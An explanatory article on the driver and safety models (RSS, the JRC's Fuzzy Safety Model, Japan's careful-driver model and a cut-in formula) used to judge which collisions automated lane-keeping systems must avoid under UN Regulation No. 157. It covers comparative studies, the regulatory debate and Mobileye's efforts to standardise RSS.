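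| Model | Wrongly classed as unpreventable (of 99 cut-ins) | Braked without a cut-in (of 243,897 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| FSM | 0 | 15,782 |
| Japan's competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| Cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |

The FSM braked in 6.5% of the pairs and RSS in 0.3%, but RSS braked much harder. In one case the RSS driver slowed by 25 m/s (90 km/h). The FSM's braking was mostly mild, and it braked hard less often than the real drivers did. The real drivers had slowed at some point in 190,063 of the cases, though often for reasons unrelated to the neighbouring car. Mattas and colleagues argue that sudden hard braking like RSS's would surprise other drivers and could harm safety and traffic flow.

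False alarms would be a serious objection to using RSS to drive a car. When RSS is used to classify collisions as preventable or not, false alarms, like the FSM's early braking, matter only if they change the classification. Counting them does not show whether they do.

The most convincing result is the failure of the two models that respond only in an emergency, Japan's model and the cut-in formula. In every case that either model classified as unpreventable, the real driver had avoided the collision without braking harder than 3 m/s². These drivers had reacted early, as one would expect of careful drivers, and did not need exceptional skill or powerful brakes.

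The study gives much weaker grounds for preferring the FSM to RSS. The researchers were evaluating their own model, which they were proposing for the regulation. Neither model made an error on the 99 cut-ins, but a model that classified every cut-in as preventable would also have made none, because the data contain no crashes. The test could therefore only show that a standard was too low, not too high. Most of the cut-ins also had closing speeds below 10 m/s, compared with 13.9 m/s in the 60 and 10 km/h example.

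Another limitation is that Mattas and colleagues did not calibrate the parameters, because they considered the sample too small. They expected different values to change how hard RSS braked but not its all-or-nothing pattern. Their FSM also used comfortable braking of 3 m/s², while the regulation's uses 4 m/s². At 60 and 10 km/h, the lower value makes the FSM start braking at 62.2 metres instead of 50.7. The regulation's version would therefore brake in at most 15,782 of the pairs, and probably fewer, though it could brake harder when it did.

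### Later comparisons

Researchers have since compared RSS with the regulation's models in other settings. Alms and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reran the JRC's published code on simulated cut-ins and again found that RSS crashed at low sideways speeds where the other three models did not.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, returned to the highD recordings in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. They selected 362 cut-ins and simulated each with ten starting gaps, from 2 down to 0.2 seconds, because the original gaps would have produced no crashes.

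In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to provoke collisions with an automated one. They then replayed each collision, keeping the attacking vehicle's path the same but letting one of the models control the automated vehicle's speed. They used the FSM with the regulation's parameters.

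The table shows how often each model failed to avoid a collision in these three studies.

| Scenarios | RSS | FSM | Cut-in formula | Japan's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cut-ins, up to 60 km/h | 5.3% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 25.5% |
| Simulated cut-ins, 70 to 130 km/h | 10.4% | 11.5% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Recorded cut-ins with varied gaps | 7.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Provoked collisions on city streets | 2.9% | 11.3% | Not tested | 20.3% |
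| Provoked collisions on Chinese highways | 19.1% | 23.6% | Not tested | 36.2% |

RSS crashed least in every row and Japan's model crashed most. If used to classify collisions as preventable, RSS would therefore have set the strictest standard in these tests, though that does not make it the best match for a competent and careful human. The percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so they do not measure how often such collisions would happen on real roads. The studies are also not entirely independent, because Alms and colleagues used the JRC's code, and de Gelder and Op den Camp relied on the JRC's descriptions of the models.

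De Gelder and Op den Camp also simulated 4,820 cases of a vehicle braking ahead. The simulated car crashed in 6 cases with RSS and 15 with the FSM, compared with 1,303 with Japan's model and 2,202 with the cut-in formula. These differences are weak evidence about the regulation, because the formula applies only to cut-ins and the study's version of Japan's driver doesn't respond until the time to collision falls below two seconds. In Annex 3, that driver starts responding when the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

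The researchers were mainly concerned with how testers simplify a scenario. In the regulation's simulated cut-in, the intruding vehicle keeps a constant forward speed, but real drivers often speed up or slow down as they change lanes. The researchers simulated each recorded scenario in full and again in several simplified forms, then checked whether the result was the same. For cut-ins, including the intruding vehicle's average acceleration improved the agreement. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made it worse, because the simulated driver had less time to react. The size of the effect varied from model to model. The researchers recommend that the regulation require testers to justify their choice of simplification, since two authorities using the same driver model could otherwise reach different verdicts.

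The choice of model can matter just as much. Xiao and colleagues replayed 408 city collisions with RSS, the FSM and Japan's model. All three models avoided the collision in 73.8% of cases, and none did in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the collision counted as preventable depended on the model. The figure for motorways may differ, because these collisions happened on streets in Boston and Singapore, where vehicles can hit each other at angles that make braking alone of little help.

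## How the models were chosen and what became of RSS in later rules

The choice of model helped determine how strict the regulation would be, and governments and carmakers argued over it for about two years. Japan's driver model came first, in early 2020. Later that year the JRC suggested using RSS alongside it. By June 2021, however, the JRC was proposing its own FSM, and the car industry was raising concerns.

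### The first cut-in rules

The regulation's drafters first had to decide when an ALKS must avoid a car that cuts in. In January 2020, OICA, which represents carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, commented jointly on proposed deceleration thresholds. Two days later, Japan proposed thresholds for a cut-in test. In February, Germany submitted its reasons for the cut-in requirements, and OICA submitted its own avoidance criteria. The list of United Nations working documents for 2020 contains nothing from Mobileye or from Intel, which had bought Mobileye in 2017.

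The regulation includes both a binding cut-in formula and Japan's driver model. The formula probably came from Germany. In *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, a set of slides from November 2020, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi labelled it "DE" and Japan's model "JP". They considered the two roughly equivalent, though Japan's model classed slightly fewer collisions as preventable.

### The JRC's proposal to use RSS

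Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi of the JRC gave their presentation at a workshop run by a Japanese government research programme. They praised Japan's approach as transparent and simple. But they objected that nobody had properly validated its results, that it would be hard to extend to more complex situations, that its attentive driver might not be representative, and that it gave no credit for what modern technology could add to safety.

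Their alternative was a "safety envelope", a space around the vehicle that its controller must keep clear of other traffic. If the parameters are correct, a vehicle that does this will not be responsible for causing an accident. They listed RSS, Nvidia's Safety Force Field and fuzzy-logic frameworks as possible ways to calculate the envelope, and used RSS as their worked example. The JRC was already familiar with RSS, which comes first in the methods chapter of its *New approaches for automated vehicles certification* (2020).

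Ciuffo and colleagues saw two drawbacks to a rule requiring every ALKS to stay within the envelope. It would limit how manufacturers designed their systems, and its fixed parameters might hold back innovation. They instead proposed using the envelope only to decide which collisions were preventable. This would avoid assumptions about how well humans drive, but it could not show whether automated vehicles would be statistically safer than humans.

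Ciuffo and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cut-ins, giving RSS a response time of one second. They chose this value after exchanges in a UN subgroup on validation methods, so RSS had apparently come up in the UN's technical discussions by then. The JRC's 2022 study used 0.75 seconds. In the 60 and 10 km/h example, the longer response time raises the RSS safe distance from 42.5 to 49.8 metres, and the smallest gap at which the simulated driver can avoid a crash from 27.2 to 30.7 metres. Even with this slower response, they found RSS "significantly more ambitious" than the other two models.

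RSS also crashed in slow, close cut-ins, as it would in the later study. Japan's driver model avoided these crashes by not braking, so the other car ended up behind it. In 2020 the JRC researchers called this behaviour unrealistic, but by 2022 they were treating the same crashes as a weakness of RSS.

Their solution in 2020 was to combine the two models. A collision would count as unpreventable only if both Japan's driver and the RSS driver crashed. An ALKS would then have to avoid every collision that either driver could avoid, a stricter standard than either model sets alone. They expected that a model based on technology could completely replace the human driver model once the first automated systems were on the market.

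Mattas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that both RSS and the FSM had been proposed for the amendment to the regulation, but they did not say who had proposed RSS. They called it an "industry proposed safety framework", which may refer only to its origin. The clearest evidence is the 2020 presentation, which suggests that the proposer was the JRC rather than Mobileye. However, the researchers made that proposal at a workshop, not by submitting a text to the UN.

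According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the industry instead wanted to calibrate a detailed driver model until its simulated accident rate was close to the real rate on German motorways. An automated system would be safe enough if it had fewer accidents than this model across all the simulations. This "positive risk balance" would have set an overall safety target without sorting individual collisions into preventable and unpreventable. Ciuffo and colleagues thought the method suitable for assessing automated vehicles already in use, but objected to using it for approval because it lacked transparency and nobody had shown the driver model or the chosen scenarios to be representative.

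### From RSS to the Fuzzy Safety Model

The debate over models continued because Germany proposed in September 2020 to raise the regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h and allow lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, most of the countries that spoke supported the proposal, but Switzerland opposed the higher speed. A special interest group began work on the changes in January 2021, and the European Commission and the industry bodies exchanged papers about the models over the following months.

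| Date in 2021 | Submitted by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | CLEPA and OICA | Observations on the Commission's "alternative approach" to assessing ALKS performance |
| 7 May | Commission and JRC | Alternative assessment of ALKS performance |
| 9 June | CLEPA and OICA | Anticipatory behaviour and the higher speed limit |
| 30 June | Commission and JRC | The FSM, additional scenarios and grading by difficulty |
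| 8 July | CLEPA and OICA | Concerns with the proposed performance model |
| 8 July | CLEPA and OICA | Feasible decelerations |
| 10 September | CLEPA and OICA | Comments on the amendments for higher speeds |

The May paper, the European Commission's *Alternative assessment of ALKS performance* (2021), responded to OICA's comments on additional scenarios and on grading them by difficulty. The June paper is the first in the United Nations' 2021 document list to name the FSM in its title. No title in the list mentions RSS, so it is unclear whether April's "alternative approach" was still the RSS-based proposal or already the FSM.

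The titles of the industry papers show what was in dispute, but not the detailed arguments. CLEPA and OICA had concerns about the performance model itself and raised the questions of how much anticipation to expect and how hard an ALKS could brake. These questions matter for the FSM because it relies on early braking.

Mattas and colleagues argue that the reference model would not force every manufacturer to copy its driving style, because a manufacturer may use any control strategy that is as safe as the model. An automated system might also react faster than the 0.75 seconds they assumed for the simulated driver, which would give it more freedom in how it brakes.

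That reply is correct, but the model can still push a manufacturer to make its system react earlier. Suppose a car doing 10 km/h is 55 metres ahead of an ALKS vehicle doing 60 km/h. The cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, with the lane marking halfway between them, and the slower car drifts across at 0.4 m/s. The FSM starts to react almost at once and avoids the collision. If the ALKS does nothing until the other car is 0.3 metres over the marking, only 16.8 metres remain, but it needs 20.9 under the cut-in formula. To match the FSM, the manufacturer must make the system anticipate the cut-in, or give it faster reactions or stronger braking than the formula assumes.

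In September 2021 the interest group reported a "new performance model introduced for reference", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN working party on automated vehicles forwarded the amendments in January 2022 for a vote that June. The adopted text included the FSM and Japan's model as guidance, but not RSS.

The interest group is not known to have explained publicly why it left out RSS. The JRC's study suggests several reasons for the JRC's own preference, including the needless crashes in slow cut-ins and RSS's all-or-nothing braking. Another is that RSS, unlike the FSM, is poorly suited to grading scenarios by difficulty. Mattas and colleagues found that it braked so early and hard that even cases close to the limit looked easy. Authorities would need such grading if they could test any scenario, which the group discussed as a way to keep manufacturers from tuning a system to a few known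 tests.

RSS may still have influenced the result indirectly. In 2020 the JRC wanted to count a collision as unpreventable only if both RSS and Japan's driver model crashed. In 2022 Mattas and colleagues described the FSM's unpreventable cases as close to the intersection of those from RSS, Japan's model and the cut-in formula. The FSM alone therefore did roughly what the combination was meant to do. The same institute worked on both, so some influence is plausible. However, fuzzy-logic frameworks were already on the JRC's list in 2020, so the FSM was not simply invented to replace RSS after it had failed.

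### Mobileye's efforts elsewhere

Mobileye and Intel are not among the submitters in the 2021 list either. They could have contributed through a trade association or in meetings, but there is no known Mobileye submission on Regulation No. 157 to compare with those of Japan, Germany and the JRC.

The company was much more visible in voluntary standards. Intel (2019) announced that China ITS, a Chinese standards body, had approved a proposal to base a safety standard on RSS. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* adds that the International Organization for Standardization adopted, as a technical report, an industry paper that included RSS, but it does not mention the UN regulation.

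Jack Weast, Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards, also chaired a working group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The project was originally called "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making", and companies such as Nvidia, Google and Uber took part. The IEEE published the result in 2022 as IEEE 2846, a standard on what safety-related models for automated driving should assume about other road users, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It does not require developers to use RSS, but it is still close to one of Mobileye's original aims, which was for regulation to set such assumptions.

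### The proposal for the EU's rules

In June 2021, Weast and his Intel colleague Maria Soledad Elli made a direct attempt to bring RSS into the EU's separate draft rules for automated driving systems. They pointed out in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) that the draft required "sufficient space" and forbade "harsh braking" without defining either. They proposed using the RSS distances to define the space a vehicle must leave.

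They also criticised a rule for lane changes. When an automated vehicle finished changing lanes, a vehicle approaching from behind had to be at least four seconds from a collision. If the automated vehicle was doing 20 km/h and the other 50 km/h, this meant a gap of 33.3 metres, about a third of a typical city block. But if the vehicles were doing 86 and 90 km/h, four metres would be enough to satisfy the rule. Elli and Weast proposed a threshold that changes with speed:

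$$\text{TTC} \geq \frac{v_r + v_f}{2b} + \rho$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $b$ is the braking both can achieve and $\rho$ is the response time. With $b$ at 6 m/s², the threshold before adding the response time is about 0.8 seconds when both vehicles travel at around 18 km/h and 4 seconds at around 86 km/h. In the city example it is 1.6 seconds, or 13.5 metres.

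This closely resembles the cut-in formula already in Regulation No. 157. The main difference is that the UN formula uses the difference between the two speeds where the RSS version uses their sum, because the UN formula assumes that the car cutting in will keep its speed. The RSS version allows for that car braking to a stop. For the 60 and 10 km/h cut-in, with the UN's delay of 0.35 seconds, the RSS version would raise the critical gap from 20.9 to 27.4 metres.

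The proposed threshold has a weakness that Elli and Weast had themselves found in the four-second rule. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, so any gap satisfies the threshold. The full RSS formula, with the JRC's parameters, still requires 16.9 metres between two cars travelling at 50 km/h.

Elli and Weast concluded that the draft as written would harm traffic flow and safety. The EU adopted its rules in 2022 as Regulation 2022/1426, which supplements performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The Intel paper shows that Mobileye wanted RSS in European law, but not that the Commission accepted the RSS formulas.

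### The UN's 2026 regulation and the cars on the road

The UN has since moved beyond motorway systems. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists the proposals on which the EU was to take a position at the World Forum's June 2026 session. They include a new UN regulation and a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, as well as a further supplement to Regulation No. 157, so the older regulation remains in use. UN News reported that the World Forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles that month. If the new UN regulation follows the same timetable as Regulation No. 157, it will take effect in early 2027.

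RSS could be more useful in a broad regulation than in one for motorways. The two models in Regulation No. 157 cover only three scenarios, while RSS also has rules for junctions, pedestrians and places where a parked car might hide a child. This wider coverage does not show that the new regulation uses RSS.

The JRC is extending its existing models. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) let one of the Regulation No. 157 models change lanes to avoid a crash. This made the standard more demanding, especially when a vehicle approached a much slower one from behind. The original RSS rules allowed evasive steering, but the JRC had left it out of its RSS driver to match Japan's approach.

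Few Level 3 cars have reached the road, and Dona and colleagues still describe Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles as just entering the market. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, and BMW later obtained approval for its Personal Pilot L3. Neither approval is publicly known to have relied on RSS. When Mercedes-Benz received its approval, Japan's was the only driver model in the regulation's guidance, because the FSM had not yet been added.
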